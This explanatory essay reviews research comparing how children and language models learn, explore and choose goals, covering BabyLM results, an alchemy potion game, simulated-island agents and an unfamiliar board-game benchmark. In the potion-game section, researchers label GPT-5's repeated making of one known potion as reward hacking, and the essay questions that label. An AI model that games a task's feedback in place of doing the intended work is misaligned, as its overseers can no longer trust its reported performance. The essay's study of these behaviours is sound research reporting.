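A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 750,000 years to catch up with the model. By 15 she would have heard 150 million words, and the model would have processed 50,000 times as many. These estimates are rough. Amodei's figure for a whole lifetime is 100 million words, which is lower than the estimate here for a 15-year-old. But even if the ratio were off by a factor of ten, the model would have processed several thousand times as many words as the child.

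One common explanation is that children also see, hear and touch the world, so their total input is much larger than a word count suggests. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* rejects this because most sensory input is repetitive and predictable. A person who sits in a room looking at a screen takes in a huge number of bits but little new information. The essay adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that a learner could do without all of them, since a blind child still handles objects and moves around.

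Experiments with images haven't settled the matter. In the 2025 round of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on little text, the only entry to combine pictures with text did worse than the organizers' models. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) is launching a separate competition for models that use both.

Children may also need less data because they choose it well. The essay is sceptical of this too, since children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often seem to explore a computer at random. But Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex, which would be a sensible way to choose data.

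The raw ratio also exaggerates how inefficient models are, because pretraining covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages as well as what a five-year-old knows. It would be fairer to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

BabyLM has tried this comparison every year since 2023. For the 2026 round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules also limit repetition. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that reading a thousand-word article ten times uses a thousand words of the corpus but ten thousand words of exposure. Models in the smaller English track may have 100 million words of exposure, so they can go through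 their text ten times, whereas children can't replay a year of conversation.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In a September 2026 review of the BabyLM competition's first three rounds and related studies, Bazin and colleagues report best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. So a model can learn much of ordinary English grammar from 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in a year. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on this test.

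The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long debated how children come to know this, since they hear few sentences that would teach it. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small models scored barely above chance on forming such questions, and still failed when the training text grew from 10 million to 50 million words.

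Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 entries also fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even though the organizers gave the models extra training for those tasks. Another study from that year's workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

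Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing the extra training with instructions in the prompt, but concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little text. They cite earlier research in which the circuits it requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 40 to 75 times the number of words a five-year-old has heard. This matters for the teenager comparison because Amodei's case relies on in-context learning, which a model trained on a child's share of text barely has.

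Making the training more childlike has helped surprisingly little. According to Bazin and colleagues, a small model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. Arranging the text from simple to complex brought no consistent gains. In 2025 the organizers let models learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing, but models in the 100-million-word text-only track generally scored higher.

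Bazin and colleagues infer that these models and children learn by different computations. The result with child-directed speech supports this only weakly, because the role of such speech is disputed. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to talk. The failures on question formation are stronger evidence. They don't prove that children are born with rules of grammar, and Bazin and colleagues don't claim that they do.

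### Whether pretraining also stands in for evolution

Pretraining might make up for evolution as well as for parents and school. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a newborn has a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and turns toward faces and voices from birth. If so, the trillions of words used in pretraining don't show that a model learns less efficiently than a child.

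When Patel raised this possibility, Sutskever said that pretraining is meant to play both roles but differs greatly from each. He thinks evolution helped people a lot with sight and movement, which our ancestors needed. That could explain why ten hours of driving lessons are enough, since he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

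That better learning may have come from evolution. If so, evolution passed on more a way of learning than a stock of knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text take up around 40 terabytes, over 50,000 times as much. Like evolution, the outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose scores the starting state on how well a lifetime of learning turns out. Pretraining scores a model on predicting text, so it favours better learners only where learning from earlier text helps predict later text, which is how in-context learning arises.

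If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for humans, that can explain why pretraining takes so much data. But the finished model should then learn new things about as readily as a person does.

### Teaching people and models the same thing

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess and taught it to 72 people and three open-weight models: DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Presley", which always named the two people in the same order. The test added reversed statements ("Presley is worse than Lincoln") and comparisons between people further apart.

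The models that learned by fine-tuning needed about 35 rounds of the statements to pass 90% accuracy on them, while people needed ten. The models ended up with perfect scores on the original statements but were at chance on reversed ones. Across the whole test, they scored 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 73% when it put Presley first. People averaged 90% and 86%, excluding the 18 who hadn't learned the original statements well enough.

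Models that kept the statements in their context learned fastest, within two rounds, and did better on the test than the fine-tuned models. But they still did worse than people, and they were less accurate on some comparisons when the ranking contradicted what they expected of Einstein and Presley. Most of the people said they had worked out the full ranking and kept it in mind during the test, though nobody had told them to, and these people made almost no mistakes. The models could match them only when the researchers supplied a ranking.

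These were 2024 models, and a current reasoning model could probably sort five names without help. The fine-tuning result may be more likely to still hold, since it concerns how a standard method of changing weights handles a few new facts. It also suggests that any agent that stores its experience in its weights might learn a statement without learning what follows from it.

Other experiments have found closer resemblances. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave people and small transformers (the kind of network that language models use) a puzzle with two solutions. Each trial showed a ring of pictures and numbers, and the learner had to give the number that belonged to one of the pictures. The answer was always three steps clockwise from it. A learner could discover this rule or memorize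 a number for each picture.

Whether they learned the rule or relied on memory depended on how varied the training was. People who saw all the pictures equally often got 86% right on new pictures, where only the rule could help, while people who mostly saw the same few got 17%. When only memory could help, the first group got 7% and the second got 97%. The networks switched from rule to memory at about the same level of repetition. People learned better when the varied examples came first, but the networks didn't, which fits BabyLM's disappointing results with ordered text. The networks had only two layers and knew no language, so the similarity may be a general feature of learning from examples, and it is little evidence of how a chatbot would do in a new job.

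People and neural networks also forget in similar ways. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had both learn one task, then a second, and then return to the first. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second one faster but did worse when they returned to the first. Not everyone did worse, and Holton and colleagues distinguish "lumpers", who confused the two tasks, from "splitters", who kept them apart. The lumpers were better at learning what the tasks had in common. Interference between old and new learning therefore does not prove that a system learns in an inhuman way.

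Networks can also match people's data efficiency on narrow tasks. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) found this for image recognition, although the networks took longer to generalize. Such results make it harder to explain why pretraining needs so much data, because they are evidence against the simple view that networks learn little from each example.

### Passing a child's test and learning as a child does

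Researchers can't tell from a test score alone how a learner acquired its abilities. Any leading chatbot would get most of a five-year-old's grammar test right, after reading about 150,000 times as many words as the child has encountered. To find out whether a model learns as a child does, researchers have to look at how much experience it needed, the order in which its abilities appeared and the mistakes it made while learning.

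*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the BabyLM competition's 2026 tests, one of which compares the point in training at which a model learns each word with the age at which children learn it. Another BabyLM test, used in 2025, adapts an exercise that psychologists devised for children in the 1950s. The model has to form the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed". Both "veeded" and "ved" are possible, so the test scores the model on how closely its preferences match people's.

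A model can do better on language tasks than another model and still be less human-like. In the 10-million-word track in 2025, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks but only 8.4 for human-likeness. The winner on human-likeness scored 31.5 on that measure and 53.2 on the language tasks.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system learns, for example by counting the hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level in a language, or the attempts it needs to learn a new video game. Counting attempts is more practical for comparing finished models with people, since nobody can rerun a model's pretraining on a child's experience. Researchers can instead give a model and a person a game that neither has seen before.

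## Experiments on how models choose goals and explore

An unfamiliar game can show how well people and models explore. If the rules let players decide what to learn, it can also show what they choose. Psychologists have a theory of how people make that choice.

### Learning progress

Someone learning to juggle could practise with one ball, three or seven. One ball is too easy and seven are hopeless, so three is the sensible choice. The theory is that people find goals like this by tracking their learning progress, or how quickly they are improving. A simple version of the formula is

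$$LP_g = c_g^{\text{recent}} - c_g^{\text{earlier}}$$

The first term on the right is the share of successes in the last ten attempts at goal g, and the second is the share in the ten before those. Suppose the juggler always succeeds with one ball, has gone from two successes in ten to five with three balls, and has never managed seven. Her learning progress is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for one ball, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for three, and 0 − 0 = 0 for seven, so she practises with three. When she stops improving at three balls, her progress there falls to zero, and she has a reason to try four. If she always chose the hardest goal instead, she would keep trying seven balls and failing.

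*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends ignoring the sign of the change in success rate. If the juggler takes a month off and her success with three balls drops from 90% to 60%, the simple formula gives −0.3, which makes three balls her least attractive goal. The absolute value, 0.3, would lead her to practise with three balls again.

Several experiments support the theory. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people chose freely among activities of different difficulty, and both competence and learning progress influenced their choices. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting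 it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. They tended to switch to characters that were new or offered more learning progress, and the children who cared more about progress also learned more.

Engineers have built the same signal into autotelic agents, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The programmer supplies a formula for learning progress, and the agent uses it to decide which of its goals to practise. Other designs pair a teacher program that proposes difficult tasks with a student program that learns to do them. A language model isn't given such a formula, though it might have learned something similar from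 the writing of curious people.

The simple formula misses one kind of progress. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until she succeeds, so her measured competence stays at zero, but each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress. They measure how much of the search remains:

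$$L_g = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences tried}}{\text{number of possible sequences}}$$

If there are 12 possible sequences and the player has tried nine different ones without success, L = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. A low value means the player is close to the solution. L drops to zero once the player finds it.

### An alchemy game with six potions

To test whether people follow this signal, Molinaro and colleagues had 175 university students play a game as apprentice alchemists. The game had six potions, each with a secret recipe. On every turn, the player picked a potion, added two or four ingredients in some order, and saw whether the flask filled. Four ingredients were available for each potion, so a two-ingredient recipe had 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences and a four-ingredient recipe had 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Some recipes shared parts, so knowing one could help the player find another.

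After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the students had 144 turns on which they chose the potion themselves. They then took a surprise test that asked for each potion four times without feedback and included two new potions whose recipes they could infer from the others. Nobody had warned the students about the test or offered them anything for learning recipes, so those who learned several did it largely for its own sake.

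Many students stayed with one potion until they had solved it and then moved on to another. Some who had learned all six went through them again, apparently to stay in practice. A formula based on performance and latent learning progress best described an estimated 63% of the students, compared with 12% for a formula using ordinary learning progress. They tended to choose potions that they hadn't mastered but were close to solving.

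Some automated research systems already rely on language models to judge which problems are interesting, assuming that models have absorbed human judgement. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a text version of the game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They ran it 50 times with each of five models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the open-weight Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. They included the results of all earlier turns in the prompt so that the models could learn in context. They also explained the rules, but didn't tell the models whether to learn all the recipes or make as many potions as possible.

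One of the measures was goal entropy, which is high when a player spreads its choices evenly:

$$H = -\sum_{g=1}^{6} p_g \ln p_g$$

Here p_g is the share of free turns on which the player chose potion g. A player who chose all six equally often would score ln 6, or about 1.79, and one who always chose the same potion would score 0. These are the averages:

| Player | Correct on free turns | Correct in surprise test | Same potion as last turn | Goal entropy |
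|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

On the free turns, GPT-5 made the right potion more than twice as often as people did, but it scored only about a third as well in the test. In a typical run it found one recipe, usually a short one, and made that potion repeatedly. Its entropy of 0.12 is about what a player would get by choosing one potion 97.5% of the time and one other potion the rest of the time. Each of the six potions came up equally often in the test, so a player who knew only one recipe could expect to score 1/6, or 0.17, which was GPT-5's median score.

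GPT-5 could have learned all six recipes in the turns it had. Four recipes had 12 possible sequences and two had 24, so trying every sequence would take at most 4 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 96 turns, and the game had 144. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as a sign of reward hacking. That label is debatable because the prompt gave no purpose for the model to subvert, and GPT-5 filled the flask, which was the only outcome it received feedback on.

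Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, but usually failed to make it. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion in the list most often, and its median accuracy on the free turns was zero. Since no recipe had more than 24 possible sequences, it must have repeated sequences that had already failed. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same structure, its accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.45, so the original score understates what the model could do.

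The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which moved between potions about as often as people did, learned nearly all the recipes, and scored higher on the test than the best group of students, 75 people who averaged 0.86. The experiment does not show why Gemini differed from the other models, or whether its varied choices came from tracking learning progress. Molinaro and colleagues compared what players did but did not fit the learning-progress formulas to the models' choices. Centaur also varied its choices, but it learned very little.

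### What reasoning, personas and a newer model changed

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, which might explain its narrow choices. The researchers therefore had three of the models reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. GPT-5's accuracy on the free turns rose to 0.99 and its test score to 0.32, but its entropy fell to 0.04 as it made one potion even more consistently. Qwen3 32B's choices became somewhat more varied, with entropy rising from 0.20 to 0.73, and its test score doubled to 0.38. Gemini got a perfect test score.

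A hundred words is very little for a model that can reason at length, and each new prompt left out the reasoning from earlier turns. If GPT-5 had planned to learn all six recipes, it would have had to make that plan again on the next turn. The result doesn't show how GPT-5 would play if it could reason for longer and save its plans.

In another prompt, the researchers told GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen to act as university students taking part in a study for course credit. GPT-5's behavior hardly changed. Gemini cycled through all six potions about ten times per run, five times as often as real students. Replacing the game's key words with invented ones such as "dax" and "blicket" made little difference to which goals the models chose, so the results probably don't depend on the models' associations with alchemy.

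Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original game through a web browser, with the same instructions as people and medium reasoning effort. Its accuracy was 0.27 on the free turns and 0.18 in the test, and its entropy was 0.30. It tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. This result makes it less likely that the text format caused the difference between models and people, but the researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have had trouble reading or operating the screen.

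Most of the models in this study date from 2025, and the one newer model, which used a browser, is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The text version of the experiment would be easy to repeat with those later models, preferably letting them reason fully and keep notes in a file.

### Exploring when someone asks for it

Models have done much better in Little Alchemy 2, a different alchemy game in which players try to discover as many elements as they can. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to make new elements. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared models with 29,493 people. In 500 turns, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25. OpenAI's early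 reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

The study distinguished two reasons to try an element. One is uncertainty, which is higher for elements that the player has rarely used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

T is the number of turns so far and t_e is how many times the player has chosen element e. After 100 turns, an element the player has never used scores about 2.1, and one she has used nine times scores about 0.7. The other reason is empowerment, which means opening up further possibilities. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. If we value an element by the number of others it leads to, a combination with a 50% chance of producing "human" is worth 0.5 × 83 = 41.5, while one that is certain to produce "alien" is worth 1.

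People used both uncertainty and empowerment to choose what to try. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mostly on uncertainty, while o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, led the larger models to try more new combinations, but most of those produced nothing.

Pan and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for the cause. A language model processes its input in successive layers, and the signals that best matched uncertainty and the model's choices appeared in the first two, while the best match for empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They concluded that the model in effect decides before it has worked out which elements are most useful. Switching off the empowerment signal made the model use empowerment even less, which suggests that the signal affects its choices, but strengthening the signal didn't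 help. A later version of the study reports that a DeepSeek reasoning model explored longer and more thoroughly, repeatedly going back over past attempts.

Reasoning is a more likely explanation for o1's success in Little Alchemy 2 than memorized recipes. Lists of the recipes are easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some, but GPT-4o was probably trained on many of the same lists and did worse than people. In the potion game, however, reasoning did not make GPT-5 explore more broadly. The difference may be that Little Alchemy 2 assigns discovery as the goal. Reasoning can make a model much better at exploring without making it more inclined to explore when it hasn't been asked to.

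Older experiments found weaknesses even when exploration was useful for the task. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separately measures the reward a model misses by not finding the best option and the reward it misses by not using what it found. Most of the 2024 models it covers explored no better than random choice. Mistral Large explored better, but lost most of its reward by not using what it found.

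In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) also tested exploring and exploiting separately. All the models did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method, at choosing the best option from past results. They were more useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options and the options had meanings that a model could understand.

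### Finding something and making use of it

A curious person who comes across something unexpected will usually look into it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested in April whether AI agents do the same by planting complete solutions in the environments where they were working. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the agents found the solutions in 79 to 81% of runs but used them in only 37 to 50% of cases. More computation, a better choice of tools and the right training data all helped, but even with the best combination, agents ignored the solutions in most trials.

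Avoiding what looks like cheating probably doesn't fully explain why an agent might leave a ready-made answer alone. The set-ups that made the most use of planted solutions also scored best on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied a related failure in May. They call it premature exploitation, which means acting on what usually works before learning how the present environment works. They put agents into three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps with no task except to explore and gather information. One was a simulated household, one was a science laboratory, and one was a crafting game with hidden recipes. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open-weight models. Each world had a list of M checkpoints, such as places to reach or objects to find, and an agent's score was the share it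 discovered:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{M}$$

An agent that found 8 of 20 checkpoints would have a coverage score of 0.4. Agents rewarded only for finishing tasks during training often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places. Ye and colleagues then trained small models on a mixture of ordinary tasks and free exploration, rewarding exploration by coverage. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of several attempts in the same world. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the algorithm makes the actions in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely. The trained models explored more widely. They also completed more tasks when they could first explore, write a summary of what they had found, and keep it in their context.

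This shows that engineers can train a model to explore, at least in worlds where they can list in advance what is worth finding. But the designers, not the models, chose what went on the list. A curious person entering an unfamiliar house has no such list, and may be most interested in something the house's designer never thought of.

Exploration can be useful even without a reward. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze by wandering through it without food, and use that knowledge once food appears. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports similar latent learning in language models, which performed better after a period of exploring without reward.

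### Thirty hours on an island

In the most ambitious of these experiments, agents could explore a simulated island but had no list of things to find. In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026) ran 13 agents on Claude Opus 4.7, each on its own copy of the island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents, which the researchers named Eko, read text descriptions of their surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its files, including one for events and one for knowledge.

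The agents built towers, climbed hills, held bowling matches and drew pictures with the cubes. One spelled its name. Another set itself the challenge of hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground, and did it. A third recorded a juggling run of 50 catches, noticed that the catches were too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake, though they leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

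The agents also learned from the experience. The researchers gave each agent one hour on a fresh island to complete an assigned task, and compared it with an identical agent whose files were empty. When the task was to build towers five blocks high, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 agents with empty files. When the task was to put objects on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects there and the others 3.5. The experienced agents were no better at building one very tall tower.

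To confirm that the notes were responsible, Cloos and colleagues deleted particular pieces of knowledge from them. To build more than two towers, an agent needs new cubes, which it can create by throwing the rock hard enough. Without its notes on this trick, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Six agents also discovered that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

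Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers deleted this from its notes. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and didn't get onto one in 30 hours. A third compared measurements that weren't comparable and attributed the ring's long flight to aerodynamics, which the simulation doesn't model.

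The experiment doesn't show that the agents learned because they chose their own activities, since it had no comparison group that spent 30 hours on assigned ones. The agents also had some encouragement from a file that described Eko as curious and easily bored, and from an automatic message, sent whenever an agent stopped, to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Without the hourly resets, the agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

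The description of Eko's character may not have mattered much. Five more agents, run without it and with a simpler system prompt, took up about as wide a range of activities. The choice of model seems to have mattered more. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or tidying their files. GPT-5.5 ran in a different harness (the software around the model) from Claude, which may explain some of the difference. Another model rated the play of three Claude models without knowing which was which, and it scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high as the small Haiku 4.5.

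### What a small game can show about having goals

In the potion game, players choose among six goals that someone else devised. Molinaro and colleagues point out that people also invent goals, which the potion game can't test but the island experiment can. Nobody suggested bowling or spelling "EKO" to the agent, so these count as goals it chose itself, even if a programmer had told it to be curious.

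Both experiments still depend on a prompt. A model that has learned to be a helpful assistant may treat the question "Which potion would you like to create?" as a request for a potion, and the safest way to comply is to make one it already knows. If the prompt had asked GPT-5 to learn as much as possible, it might well have learned all six recipes, which would show that it was able to learn them but didn't do so unasked. The students weren't asked to learn as much as possible either, though they may have guessed that a psychologist's game had a purpose.

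Boredom could also explain part of the difference. Making the same potion 144 times is tedious for a person but, as far as anyone knows, not for a language model. The students may therefore have varied their goals partly because they wanted a change, as well as because they wanted to learn. Boredom would still be useful to a learner, since it pushes people away from goals once they can learn nothing more from them.

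A short game is also a poor test of whether a goal means anything to the player. A student who discovers she likes puzzles can look for more of them next week. Each run of the potion game starts with no record of the others, so the model can't build on a preference that appeared in an earlier run. The island agents could at least return to a project the next hour. One of them drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, after checking its list of earlier ones, though it had no way to take up drawing outside the island.

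### Whether differing from people means doing worse

GPT-5 played the potion game better than people if the aim was to fill flasks, succeeding 87% of the time compared with their 40%. It did worse only if the aim was to learn recipes, and nobody had told it that this was the aim. Molinaro and colleagues themselves say that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable.

In a second game, players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time. Switching to another kind empties the net, but is sometimes worth it because the offers change. People stick with their first choice too long. On a scale where 0 is ideal and higher numbers mean too much persistence, people averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. Gemini was closer to ideal than people were, but filled only about as many nets as they did.

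Other differences are faults whether the aim is to learn or to make potions. Examples are favouring a potion because it comes first in a list and repeating a recipe that has already failed.

The lack of variety between runs matters most when many copies of a model work on the same problem. Among the 175 students, Molinaro and colleagues identified eight who, somewhat like GPT-5, kept making a few potions they had mastered. Their success rate was 0.67 on the free turns and 0.46 in the test. Eight such students make little difference to a class where most others are trying everything, but if nearly every copy of a model plays that way, no other copy makes up for it. The Opus 4.7 agents on the island, however, developed different habits, so some found techniques that others missed. Cloos and colleagues propose having agents share their discoveries, which could also expose false beliefs, since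 different agents tended to make different mistakes.

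## Tests of learning by repeated play in unfamiliar games

The alchemy game tested what models choose to practise. Whether practice makes them better is hard to test with a familiar task. If an agent loses its first game of chess and wins its fifth, it may have learned from the games in between, or it may have begun to draw on the many chess games in its training data. The training data can't contain the rules of a newly invented game, so an agent that improves at one has probably learned from playing it.

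In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and make some rules contradict common sense. In one game, an office worker earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. A model that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly until it learns from what happens in the game.

Keeping a test unfamiliar takes effort. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third in a series of puzzle tests and gives evidence that models had trained on puzzles like those in the earlier tests. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, though the prompt had never explained the colour code. Even without seeing the secret test puzzles, a developer can generate millions of similar ones, and a model trained on those has less to work out during the test.

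### A board game that models didn't get better at

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports on repeated play of Earthborne Rangers, a game in which players explore a wilderness and pursue objectives using a deck of 24 cards that they choose beforehand. The research group Epoch AI picked the game because it is obscure and consists almost entirely of text on cards. Epoch's test, EBR-bench, covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

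GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, but had to learn how to play well. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. It also encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes, but their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert had achieved. They scored modestly better than models from a year earlier, but did so from the start, so the improvement didn't come from practice.

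Epoch traced much of the trouble to fatigue, which moves cards out of the player's deck. When the deck runs out, the day ends. The expert lost about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and random play lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Epoch's figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula, in which f is the fatigue per round and one more card leaves the deck each round anyway:

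$$\text{rounds per day} \approx \frac{24}{1 + f}$$

This gives 15 rounds for the expert, 7.7 for the two models and 5.3 for random play, so the models had about half as much time as the expert to pursue objectives. After 30 playthroughs, they still hadn't learned to deal with enemies before moving on.

The models also experimented very little. Epoch sorts decks into 32 types, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. But each model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Two earlier models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

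Bad notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests the models had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

### Measuring what practice adds

A flat line of scores can hide some learning, because an agent may spend its early playthroughs on experiments or simply get lucky in them. In late July, Epoch added a more direct measure, which Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* sets out. For a model that plays ten times, the learning score is

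$$L_{\text{AI}} = \max(s_9, s_{10}) - \max(s'_1, s'_2)$$

The scores s₉ and s₁₀ come from the last two playthroughs of the long run. The scores s′₁ and s′₂ come from a separate run in which the same model plays only twice and knows that both attempts count. Suppose a model ends its long run with scores of 6 and 9, and gets 3 and 4 in the short run. Its learning score is 9 − 4 = 5 objectives. The formula takes the better of two scores from each run, so the long run gains no advantage from having more chances at a lucky score. The model can also learn from its first attempt in the short run, so the formula measures what eight further playthroughs add.

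Epoch couldn't do this with people, because nobody can play a game ten times and then forget it. For a person who plays n times, it used

$$L_{\text{human}} = \max(s_{n-1}, s_n) - \max(s_1, s_2)$$

This can exaggerate human learning. People knew that their first playthroughs didn't count, so they might have tried odd things that lowered their early scores. If the model in the example had scored only 1 and 2 at the start of its long run because it was experimenting, the human formula would give it 7 instead of 5. Epoch read the records and found that people made a serious effort from the beginning, which makes a large distortion less likely.

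The human study ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026. Epoch recruited 15 people, some of whom already knew the game, through the benchmark creators' networks, and 13 stayed to the end. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching ten objectives and 50% for reaching fifteen. They used a text interface like the models' and could stop early if they announced beforehand which two playthroughs would count. The top human score is now a perfect 21. The group was small, motivated and connected to the benchmark's creators, so its median can't be taken as the median for people in general.

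### One powerful card, and then some learning

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, the average performance of frontier models passed the human median for the first time, and occasional runs equalled the best person. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarizes the researcher's reports, reports that Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts. The jump came from a single card that lets a player skip much of the work of managing fatigue and planning journeys.

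On 22 September Epoch banned the card, saying it wanted a broader measure of learning than whether a model can find "one weird trick". The ban is open to criticism, since finding a trick is part of learning a game and the best human player had used the same card. But a player can notice a powerful card by reading the card database, without playing, so a perfect score doesn't show how much Astra learned from practice. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully, and when Epoch retested several of them under the ban, their scores didn't change significantly.

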